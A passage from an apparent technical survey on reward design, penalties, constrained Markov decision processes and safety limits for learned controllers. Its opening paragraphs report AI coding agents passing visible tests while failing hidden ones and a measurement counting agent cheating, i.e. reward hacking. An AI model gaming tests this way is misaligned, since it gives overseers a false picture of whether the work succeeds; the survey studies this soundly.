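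*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. Nearly every model passed almost all the visible tests, but stronger models had a smaller gap between their visible and hidden scores. Longer searches for a solution didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

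These results suggest separating skill at the intended task from effort put into raising the proxy. A more skilled agent may find an intended solution that a weaker one can't, while a longer search gives the same agent more chances to find a shortcut. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measure also includes ordinary mistakes, because a weak programmer can pass simple tests and fail combined ones without exploiting anything. Better optimisation of the same reward can also help, as it did in Yoo and colleagues' vehicle experiment.

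Models of different sizes often also differ in training, prompting and design, so *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, draws no general conclusion about scale from their hacking rates. Results also depend on how cheating is scored. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the task length at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success.

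### Stopping early or staying close

An engineer can also limit how far training goes. Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule that needs an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. With the proxy scaled to length 1, training should stop when the proxy reward rises by less than sin θ per unit of distance moved. In the flat example, the angle is about 37 degrees and sin θ is 0.6. Moving along the left-leaning edge would raise the proxy reward by only 0.37 per unit of distance, so training stops at the edge, before the true reward falls.

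The rule prevented every decline in their experiments, but it can also stop when continuing would raise the true reward. If the true reward had increased to the left instead of the right, at the same angle to the proxy, following the edge would have raised it by 0.92, and stopping would have given up that gain. On average, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The engineer also needs a reliable value of θ, because the true reward can still decline if the real angle is larger than that value.

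*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) examines systems that generate several answers and pick the one with the highest proxy score. Softening this choice by a suitable amount kept the true reward near its peak. But in some cases the true reward fell or stayed flat as the number of answers grew, then rose sharply, so stopping early would have missed the improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues instead penalise a policy for moving away from the base policy. They prove that

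$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\tilde\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from those of the base policy. If the right side is positive, the true reward must have improved.

This guarantee depends heavily on the correlation. For a given χ², the largest possible gain in the proxy is √χ² standard deviations. With r = 0.985, the guarantee applies once the policy achieves 17% of that maximum, but with r = 0.5 the policy has to achieve 87%. The guarantee doesn't apply to the sweeping valve, because the PID controller never visits most of the errors the sweep passes through.

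They tested this penalty in five environments. The table gives the median true reward across five training runs for the three environments from Pan and colleagues. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
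| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Policies optimised for the proxy alone did far worse than the base policy in all three tasks. With the penalty, policies did better than the base policy in every task, though only slightly in the COVID task. For the glucose task, Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the rewards used by Pan and colleagues, so the result isn't a repeat of the earlier experiment. The true reward is now the patient's health, and the proxy overemphasises the cost of insulin.

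In the glucose task, penalising differences in actions, instead of differences in the states reached, failed to improve on the base policy. A policy can give slightly less insulin at each step, which barely changes its actions, and still let the patient's glucose drift far outside the healthy range. A valve controller could have the same problem, since a small lasting change in position eventually produces a change in flow almost four times as large.

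The results with the penalty use whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward. An engineer who can't measure the true reward can't choose the strength this way. The theory is only a partial substitute, because the strength it recommends depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward.

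## What a single reward number can express about safety

For some safety requirements, no penalty is the right size, even if the engineer knows the true reward and the plant perfectly. Whether a penalty can work depends on what "safe" means. For a limit on the flow through a valve, the requirement could be that

- the flow never crosses the limit,
- the average number of crossings per run stays below some value, or
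- the share of runs with any crossing at all stays below some value.

The simplest way to put any of these into a reward is to subtract a penalty whenever the flow crosses the limit.

### What a penalty per crossing can state

A penalty can express "never" if some policy avoids crossings with certainty and the reward gained by crossing has an upper bound. The penalty then only has to exceed the threshold derived earlier for large penalties. If disturbances make some risk unavoidable, no policy can guarantee "never", and the penalty only sets how much return the controller gives up to reduce the risk.

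A penalty can also fail when zero risk is possible. Suppose a controller can average any number x of crossings per run, and its return is 2√x. With a penalty of μ per crossing, the best choice is x = 1/μ². A penalty of 10 leaves 0.01 crossings per run and a penalty of 100 leaves 0.0001, but no finite penalty brings x to zero, because the slope of the return is infinite at x = 0. This can't happen in a plant with finitely many states and actions, because the return gained per crossing has an upper bound there.

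When a safety requirement caps the share of runs with a crossing, a penalty per crossing measures the wrong thing. Suppose one controller has one crossing in each of 10 runs out of 100, while another has 10 crossings in a single run and none in the other 99. Both average 0.1 crossings per run, so without discounting they receive the same average penalty, but 10% of the first controller's runs have a crossing and only 1% of the second's do.

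Penalising only the first crossing in each run fixes this, because the average number of first crossings per run equals the share of runs with a crossing. If a crossing ends the run, every crossing is a first crossing. Otherwise, the controller needs to observe whether the flow has already crossed. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) extends this idea by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalising the reward when the total breaks its constraint. The method handles limits on the average cost, on the probability of exceeding a total, and on the average of the worst outcomes.

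Discounting weakens the match because a controller can lower its penalty by delaying crossings as well as avoiding them. Even without discounting, a limit on the share of runs is still a limit on an average, which is a separate problem.

### Two controllers and a budget

Suppose controller A keeps the flow well away from the limit, never crosses it, and earns a reward of 0. Controller B earns a reward of 1 and crosses the limit once per run. The engineer allows an average of 0.5 crossings per run.

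If the engineer uses B on a share q of the runs, the average return is q and so is the average number of crossings. The best permitted choice is therefore q = 0.5, for example by tossing a coin before each run, which returns 0.5. With a penalty of μ per crossing, the average return becomes q(1 − μ):

| Penalty μ | A | Even mix | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |

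B is best when the penalty μ is below 1, and A is best when it is above 1. When μ is exactly 1, A and B tie with each other and with every mix of the two. The even mix always earns the midpoint between A and B, so no penalty can make it better than both. Tuning the penalty doesn't help either, because a penalty of 0.99 produces twice the permitted number of crossings and a penalty of 1.01 produces none.

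A fixed penalty can work when the trade-off is curved. Suppose a controller can choose any average number of crossings x between 0 and 1, and its return is x(2 − x). With a penalty of 1 per crossing, the single best choice is x = 0.5, exactly the limit. If the engineer sets the penalty slightly too high, at 1.1, the controller settles at 0.45, a small error in the safe direction.

### Stating the limit separately

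A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a learner's task. It consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds one or more costs with limits:

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

Here J_r is the expected return, J_c is the expected total cost and d is the limit. For the valve, the cost is 1 per crossing and d is 0.5. The engineer writes this limit directly into the specification, whereas the penalty version doesn't contain it.

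The Lagrangian combines the return and the limit into one expression:

$$L(\pi,\mu) = J_r(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big)$$

For a fixed μ, the term μd is the same for every policy, so maximising L means training on the reward minus μ times the cost. An ordinary penalty is therefore a Lagrangian with a multiplier μ that the designer chose in advance.

If μ isn't negative, L is at least as high as the return for any policy that respects the limit, so the highest L over all policies is an upper bound on the best permitted return. For the valve, this bound is 1 − μ/2 when μ is below 1 and μ/2 when μ is above 1. It is lowest at μ = 1, where it equals 0.5, the return of the even mix. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest upper bound and the best permitted return, and here it is zero.

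Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds in general if the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every limit with room to spare. In their proof, return and cost are both sums weighted by how often the policy takes each action in each state, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies lie halfway between theirs. Suppose one policy is best for a limit of 0.2 and another for a limit of 0.8. The halfway policy satisfies a limit of 0.5, and its return is the average of theirs. A graph of the best return against the limit therefore never bends upwards, so the duality gap is zero.

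The correct multiplier is the slope of this graph at the chosen limit, which is the return gained per extra crossing allowed. For controllers A and B, the graph is a straight line from 0 to 1 with a slope of 1, so a penalty of 1 suits every point on it equally well.

The theorem doesn't cover a limit of zero crossings, because the number of crossings can't fall below zero, which leaves no room to spare. It also relies on random policies. If the engineer uses the same controller for every run, only A is permitted, and the best return falls to 0 while the lowest upper bound stays at 0.5.

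Engineers may have good reasons to insist on policies that make no random choices. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Szepesvári, points out that random choices raise questions of accountability and explanation, for example in self-driving cars. But without randomness, even checking whether any policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

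The duality gap can also be nonzero when the model of the plant is uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the gap is zero when the engineer knows a transition probability exactly, but nonzero when the engineer knows only the range it lies in.

Representing the policy with a neural network adds a further error. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, its visit frequencies differ from that policy's by at most ε/(1−γ), which is 100ε at γ = 0.99. Two sets of frequencies can never differ by more than 2 in total, so at this γ the bound is informative only when ε is below 0.02.

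### The right value without the right policy

A zero gap guarantees the best value, which is 0.5 for the valve, but doesn't identify the policy that achieves it, because at μ = 1 every mix has the same Lagrangian. Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option at random a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected result, but only the same random strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit. Similarly, only a valve controller that uses B on exactly half the runs keeps the same Lagrangian when μ changes. If it used B more often, raising μ would lower the Lagrangian, and if it used B less often, lowering μ would do so.

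In 2019, Paternain and colleagues concluded that solving for the multiplier would solve the constrained problem. The same four researchers qualified this in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana et al., 2021), showing that every optimal policy for the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the right multiplier, but that other policies may maximise it too.

Their example is a robot that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. It must go from the base to one of the regions, and from a region it can either stay or return to base. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at base. If it chooses between its two available moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which meets these requirements.

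Now suppose each step at base earns 1, and each step in a region earns that region's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the robot spends half its time at base, which is too much. If one is above 1 and higher than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both equal 1, every policy earns the same. No fixed pair of multipliers produces the right behaviour.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the policy learns what to do for each multiplier value. In operation, the software raises a region's multiplier while the robot is behind on its requirement there and lowers it while the robot is ahead, so the multiplier records the shortfall. In their simulation, the policy for R₁ kept switching between always staying and always leaving. Neither met the requirement by itself, but over time the robot spent exactly a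 third of its steps in R₁.

They also tested a larger area with four regions, where the requirements were 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four.

In the small example, the robot can use memory instead of randomness. If it repeats the sequence R₀, R₁, R₁, R₀, R₂, R₂, it also spends a third of its time in each place. It has to remember how far through the sequence it is, because from base it sometimes has to go to R₁ and sometimes to R₂.

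For the valve, the same method would alternate between A and B once the multiplier was close to 1. But the guarantee covers only the long-run average. If the multiplier started at zero and rose by 0.25 after each run of B, the valve would cross its limit on four runs in a row before the multiplier reached 1.

Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a compatible conclusion in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* for a wider class of problems that includes constrained ones. They show that rewards that depend only on the state and action, not on time, can't express these problems in general. A changing multiplier avoids this restriction because it changes the reward as the controller runs.

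### Exact penalties

Optimisation has a standard way to turn a limit into a penalty without finding the exact multiplier. An *exact penalty* is zero up to the limit and proportional to the excess above it. Once its weight ρ is larger than the correct multiplier, the penalised problem has the same solution as the constrained one. For the valve, the penalised return is

$$q - \rho\,\max(0,\; q - 0.5)$$

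With ρ = 2, this rises from 0 to 0.5 as q increases from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 at q = 1. The even mix is the unique best choice, as it is for any ρ above 1. The best q is exactly at the limit because the penalty has a sharp corner there. If the penalty used the square of the excess, the best q would be 0.5 + 1/(2ρ) for any ρ of at least 1, which is always over the limit.

A reward can't include this exact penalty, because the penalty depends on q, an average over many runs, while a reward is calculated for each run, which has either one crossing or none. If the engineer applies the formula to each run separately, each run of B has an excess of 0.5 and each run of A has none, so the average return is q(1 − ρ/2). This is another straight line in q, so B is best when ρ is below 2, A is best when ρ is above 2, and they tie when ρ is exactly 2.

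Exact penalties work in predictive control, where the controller uses a model to plan ahead at every step. The planner usually considers one predicted course for each plan, so the excess over the limit at each future step is a definite number. If some plan respects the limit and the penalty weight is large enough, the planner picks the same plan as it would under an absolute limit. If a disturbance has made every plan exceed the limit, the planner still returns a plan, whereas an absolute limit would leave it without one.

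In reinforcement learning, the closest equivalent is a large penalty for breaking a strict limit. The sufficient penalty derived by Massiani and colleagues has the same role as the weight ρ. If the valve were allowed no crossings, any penalty above 1 would select A.

### Whether one number can express every goal

The valve's budget is a small counterexample to the *reward hypothesis*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time.

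Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make a different claim, that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward. For example, they argue that a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would need perception, memory and language. They assume an environment complex enough to require those abilities. They also expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. If so, a controller's skill is poor evidence that its reward is right. Their hypothesis could be true even if no single reward expressed the valve's budget.

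However, they say that a single reward can represent risk aversion and weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that weighted combinations miss some good compromises. Suppose three policies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on performance and safety. For any weights that sum to 1, the third policy scores 0.4 and at least one of the others scores 0.5 or more, so the compromise is never chosen.

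How strong this objection is depends on whether averages matter. Alternating between the two extreme policies gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the compromise on both measures. An engineer responsible for thousands of short runs might accept alternating. In a single run, the compromise gives some safety, while each extreme policy achieves one measure fully and the other not at all.

Vamplew and colleagues also argue that separate rewards are safer, because people can inspect the trade-off, find out what went wrong after an accident and change the priorities without starting again. This assumes the designers have listed the right objectives. Leaving valve wear off the list has the same effect as leaving it out of a single reward. Vamplew and colleagues accept that separate objectives wouldn't guarantee control over a system more intelligent than people.

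### Rewards that depend on the past

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) study which tasks a *Markov* reward, one that depends only on the current step, can express. They define a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible courses of events. For each definition, they prove that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. They also give efficient methods for checking whether a suitable reward exists and, if so, constructing it.

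A plant with two pumps illustrates one of their counterexamples. The engineer wants different pumps on the day and night shifts but doesn't mind which runs when. The two acceptable policies are pump 1 by day with pump 2 by night, and the reverse, while the two unacceptable ones use the same pump on both shifts. Each pair of policies contains the same four combinations of pump and shift, so under a Markov reward the two pairs have the same total return. The acceptable policies therefore can't both score higher than the unacceptable ones.

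The result assumes a fixed description of the state. If the state also includes which pump ran last, a reward for switching pumps solves the problem. Another solution is to use several rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can characterise any set of non-random policies. The engineer could keep a separate total for each pump and require each pump to run at least one shift a day.

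### The axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, including random mixtures of histories, and prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
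- *Transitivity*: preferences never run in a circle.
- *Independence*: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- *Continuity*: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one.
- *Temporal indifference*: adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a discount factor, which may depend on the step.

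The valve's budget breaks two of these axioms. A is better than B because B exceeds the limit. If the engineer mixes each equally with A, A is unchanged and returns 0, while B becomes the even mix, which respects the limit and returns 0.5. The even mix is therefore better than A, and this reversal of the preference violates independence.

The limit also violates continuity. The even mix ranks above A, and A ranks above B, but no mixture of the even mix and B is exactly as good as A. Adding any amount of B takes the even mix over the limit and makes it worse than A, while adding none leaves it better than A. Bowling and colleagues show the same two failures with their own example and conclude that constrained problems don't always fit their notion of a goal.

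Such preferences can be reasonable because a regulator may set the budget, and the engineer has to meet it however bad a crossing is. If the budget instead reflected how bad a crossing is, it would be reasonable to call the preferences irrational and ask the engineer to give them up, since the engineer could then set a fixed penalty for each crossing. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the related point that a goal must fit the axioms to be written as a reward function, which may not always be appropriate. In particular, this rules out goals that can't be compared or measured on a common scale.

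Bowling and colleagues also use the axioms to reply to Abel and colleagues. The pump example violates temporal indifference. Another counterexample involves preferring one policy to a second that differs only in a state neither ever reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this one because the two policies produce identical histories, and they assume that a goal can't distinguish between such policies.

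### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of those rewards. A single reward therefore can't express the goal of maximising one reward while keeping another above a threshold, except in trivial cases such as when every policy meets the threshold.

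Skalse and Abate define a task as a ranking of *all* policies. They use this strict definition because training rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. Many engineers need less, since a controller can perform well even if its reward misorders two terrible policies. If a reward only has to make the right policy best, then a suitable reward exists for any non-random policy that depends only on the current state. The valve's budget does not meet even this weaker requirement, because no penalty makes the even mix the only best choice.

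Skalse and Abate also consider risk aversion. An engineer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Ranking policies by the average square root of the return would give this preference, with 2.24 for the certain return and 1.66 for the gamble. They prove that when γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to such a curved function of the original return on every trajectory.

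This seems to contradict Silver and colleagues' claim that a reward can represent risk aversion, but changing the state can reconcile the two. Without discounting, suppose the state includes the total earned so far, and each step's reward is the increase in the square root of that total. Those rewards add up to the square root of the final total. Bowling and colleagues likewise suggest adding information to the state when the goal is to keep the variance of the return low.

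Skalse and Abate's last class of tasks concerns what a controller *could* do, such as remaining able to return to the starting state, even if it never does. A reward can express such a task for any particular plant, but no single reward can express it for every plant unless the task doesn't really depend on the plant. The earlier advice to penalise a valve command that is bound to cause an excessive flow belongs to this class. The valve's delay and the process it feeds determine which commands those are, so the engineer would have to rewrite the reward for each installation.

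### Writing down the valve's limit

If crossing the limit would burst a pipe, the valve must never cross it. A sufficiently large penalty can express this requirement, provided the engineer has checked that some policy respects the limit under every expected disturbance. If the valve may cross the limit occasionally, as when a permit allows a certain amount of venting per year, the engineer should specify that allowance as a limit on a separate cost. Tuning a fixed penalty until the crossings look right in simulation is unreliable, because a small change in the plant could move the controller from never crossing to crossing on every run.

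The engineer also has to specify what the average in a budget covers. With a thousand valves, an average of half a crossing per run could mean that every valve alternates between A and B, or that 500 valves cross on every run and the rest never do. If each crossing damages the valve, the second case would wear out 500 valves, so the engineer needs a budget for each valve.

An average also lets easy runs make up for hard ones. Szepesvári gives an example with two starting states, one safe and one where the controller can make a risky move. Each run that starts in the safe state earns one safety point, each risky move loses one, and the average over all runs must not fall below zero. If every run starts in the second state, the controller can never make the risky move. If 60% of runs start there, it can make the move on two-thirds of those runs.

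When the budget applies to every run separately, the controller needs to observe how much of it is left. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method by Sootla and colleagues that tracks the remaining budget for the controller and gives a reward of minus infinity once the budget is exceeded. The method aims to respect the limit with probability one, rather than only on average. If the budget is half a crossing for every run, the even mix is no longer allowed and A is the only choice, but a budget of one lets the controller use B every time.

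## Other ways to specify the task, and how to test a reward

Once the valve's limit is written as a separate cost, the controller still has to be trained to stay within it. The most common method is to keep the penalty and have the software set its size.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

After each batch of runs, the software compares the average cost in that batch, Ĵ_c, with the limit d and updates the multiplier:

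$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\mu + \eta\,(\hat J_c - d)\big)$$

The multiplier μ rises when the average cost exceeds the limit and otherwise falls, but never below zero. Between updates, μ works as an ordinary penalty weight. With the valve's budget of 0.5 crossings per run and a step size η of 0.1, a batch that averages 0.9 crossings raises μ from 1 to 1.04.

The multiplier adds up past excesses, so it works like the integral term of a PID controller and can overshoot. It grows as long as the controller breaks the limit, so it may be too large by the time the controller complies. The controller is then overcautious until the multiplier comes down. Adding a term proportional to the present excess damps this oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the whole training process as a control loop, with a controller that estimates disturbances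 and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation during training, but only in simulation.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, argue that a fixed penalty is the wrong default for a non-negotiable requirement. A penalty only sets a trade-off between the requirement and the other objectives, so finding one that produces the right level can take many full training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning, whereas anyone can see when a stated limit has been raised.

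In one experiment, Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 values, spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for a multiplier. None of the fixed penalties hit the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, and the other six overshot, at 75% or more. As step sizes, 15 of the 20 values hit the target, and the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% under the fixed penalty that came closest. The multiplier added about 5% to the training time. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a suitable fixed penalty between 1 and 2.15. Neither of their training experiments involves a controller.

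The right penalty size seems to vary a lot between control tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on five simulated tasks. The largest that kept the return above 75% of its unpenalised level was 1 in a small navigation task and 30 for a four-legged robot. The study then used these values as upper bounds for an adaptive multiplier, so the adaptive method also required a search.

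A fixed penalty can still be good enough. Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results, and that a penalty expresses a preference better than a limit does. The penalty rule of Thomas and colleagues also performed well compared with methods designed for safety, although its penalty changed during training. A multiplier lets the designer aim for a stated average. It doesn't prevent violations while its value is still being adjusted, and if no policy can meet the limit, it keeps growing, which is at least a useful warning.

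### Ending the rewards with some probability

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", soften the idea of ending an episode when the controller breaks a limit. A violation ends the future rewards only with a probability δ, which grows with the size of the violation:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i\,\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}}\right)$$

Here cᵢ⁺ is the amount by which the controller exceeds limit i, and cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a running average of the largest recent excess. The designer chooses pᵢ, the highest stopping probability allowed for that limit. The software lets the run continue and multiplies the present reward and all later ones by 1 − δ, which on average has the same effect as stopping the run with probability δ.

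A violation therefore reduces the future return by a fraction δ. If pᵢ is 0.25 and the excess is half the largest recent one, δ is 0.125. A tank controller with a return of 1,000 ahead of it then loses 125 points, while one early in training, with a return of 50 ahead, loses about 6. The penalty grows as the controller improves, without the schedule that Yoo and colleagues needed for their dynamic penalty. Because cᵢᵐᵃˣ shrinks as violations get smaller, a slight excess late in training still gives a clear signal.

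The method needs rewards that are never negative. Otherwise a violation can increase the return by reducing future losses, just as ending an episode early can. Adding 1 to every reward solves this for the tank, as it did in Traue and colleagues' work on electric motors. The method also doesn't guarantee that the controller respects a limit with pᵢ below 1. When pᵢ is 0.25, the controller still benefits from a violation that raises the later return by more than a third.

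Chane-Sane and colleagues trained a four-legged robot with more than 60 such limits, covering collisions, joint torques and walking style. They set pᵢ to 1 for collisions and hard footfalls, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the rest. On flat ground in simulation, the robot exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a penalty-based method that also tracked the commanded speed less well. They had reproduced that method themselves, and gave it some of the limits as rewards because it had trouble converging otherwise. They didn't test a plain fixed penalty.

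When any violation ended the rewards with certainty, the robot learned nothing. Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that an untrained robot always breaks some limit, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

The physical robot made 160 attempts at stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. It succeeded in 79% of them and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. It often refused to climb the stairs sideways. Treating the commanded speed as another limit instead of a reward raised the success rate to 91% and torque violations to 1.7%.

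### Barriers and filters

A barrier lowers the objective as the controller approaches the limit, whereas a penalty starts only at the limit. The usual barrier adds w·ln(distance to the limit) to the objective, where w is a small weight. The logarithm falls slowly at first and then without bound as the distance approaches zero, so a controller that starts inside the limit and moves smoothly can never gain by reaching it.

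The logarithmic term shifts the best operating point away from the setpoint. Suppose the tank's setpoint is 19, the limit is 20 and the reward without the logarithmic term is −e². Adding the term with weight w = 0.1 moves the best level to about 18.95. A learned controller also moves in steps, and one step can carry the level past 20, where the logarithm has no value. The software then has to substitute a finite penalty, which brings back the problem of choosing its size.

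A barrier can also act on the average cost. For the valve's two controllers, where using B on a share q of runs gives an average return of q and an average of q crossings, the objective becomes

$$q + w\ln(0.5 - q)$$

This is highest at q = 0.5 − w. With w = 0.05, the single best share is 0.45, just inside the budget. A fixed penalty per crossing could not do this. The barrier can because it is a curved function of an average, so the software has to estimate that average from many runs. Interior-point policy optimisation, a method from 2020, takes this approach. According to Chane-Sane and colleagues, a modified version trained a four-legged robot to walk on rough ground and made the reward easier to tune, but complicated the algorithm.

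A safety filter, also called a shield, corrects the controller's commands without changing its objective. It predicts the effect of each command before the command reaches the plant, and substitutes a safe command if the result would be unsafe. For example, if the tank's level is 18 and full flow would raise it by 3 in one step, the filter reduces the flow.

This protects the plant even from an untrained policy, which no reward can do. But the protection is only as good as the model used for the prediction. A filter for the valve would have to predict far enough ahead to cover the delay and the slow process, so that it catches a damaging command in time. If corrections don't lower the reward, training won't discourage unsafe commands, and the policy may be dangerous without the filter. A small penalty for each correction would discourage them, but its size is another number the designer has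 to choose.

### Guidance that cancels out

Limits aside, designers often add rewards simply to help the learner find its way, a practice called reward shaping. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to do this without changing which policies are best. The designer picks a function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds this to the reward when the plant moves from state s to state s′:

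$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these terms is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in the middle appears twice, with a plus sign as the end of one step and a minus sign as the start of the next. These terms cancel, leaving only the first and last states. If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the last term goes to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the run started, so every policy gains or loses the same amount.

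For the tank with Φ = −|e| and γ = 0.99, reducing the error from 5 to 3 earns a reward of 2.03, and letting it return to 5 earns −1.95. With discounting, the two steps together earn 0.0995, the same as holding the error at 5 for both steps.

A reward of +1 for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away has no such cancellation. A controller that goes back and forth forever receives 1 on every other step, for a return of about 50. One that goes straight to a goal five steps away receives about 4.9. If the task ends at the goal, going back and forth still gives a higher return, even with a bonus of 40 for arriving.

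Potential-based shaping would help a tank controller find the narrow error band, because every step towards the setpoint would earn an immediate reward. It can't fix the band reward itself, because it leaves the optimal policy unchanged even when that policy is bad. When an episode can end early, the designer must also set Φ to zero in the final state. Otherwise the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) becomes a bonus or penalty that depends on when the episode ends and in which state.

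Few designers seem to take this care. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies. At least 13 used shaping, for example to keep the car near the centre of its lane or steering straight. For the eight shaped rewards they examined most closely, no paper explicitly separated the guidance from the true objective or argued that the guidance was harmless.

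### Rewards written from a specification

An engineer can also generate the reward from existing requirements. MathWorks' reinforcement learning software can convert the weights and limits of a predictive controller into a reward made of squared costs and penalties for exceeding the limits. It can also take a step-response requirement, such as a maximum rise time and overshoot, and apply a penalty whenever the level leaves the permitted region.

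Both have problems discussed earlier. A squared error can leave a learned controller with an offset even when a predictive controller with the same cost function has none. A step-response requirement is an error band that narrows with time, so every response inside it receives the same reward. The policy also needs to observe how long ago the setpoint changed. The designer still chooses the penalties' shape and weight, the discount factor and the termination rule.

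Ni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control*, derive conditions on the weights instead. In their tasks, a group of agents has to reach a goal without breaking a limit, at the lowest cost. They give α points for reaching the goal, subtract λ for breaking the limit, which ends the episode, and subtract m points per unit of cost. Without discounting or other rewards, the conditions are

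$$\lambda > \alpha, \qquad m < \frac{\alpha}{\tau}$$

where τ is the highest total cost that a policy known to satisfy the requirements can incur. The argument is short. That policy always returns more than zero, because its cost takes away less than α. A run that breaks the limit returns less than zero, even if it also reaches the goal, and a run that does neither returns at most zero. Every failure therefore ranks below the known policy, and among successful runs the cheapest ranks highest.

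Finding τ requires first solving two simpler versions of the task. The proof covers only plants without random disturbances. A discounted version, for reaching the goal quickly, also allows a small guidance reward. By the published formulas, the guidance weight in the experiments is more than 20 times the permitted maximum. It did no visible harm, so that limit is probably much stricter than necessary.

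Ni and colleagues tested the conditions on three simulated agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. With α = 10, they set the collision penalty to 12.5, close to the calculated minimum. A penalty of 1.25 led to more collisions. A penalty of 125 prevented collisions, but the agents failed more often to cover the landmarks and took longer. The larger penalty also satisfied the condition, so it did not change the best policy, and the decline must have come from training. A well-chosen fixed penalty was enough in this task, though they used only three random seeds and did not try an adaptive multiplier.

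### Rewards written by a language model

In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the code for both the reward and the observations. In each of 30 rounds, the model received earlier programs and their results and wrote a new program. The software then trained agents on it and recorded how often they succeeded.

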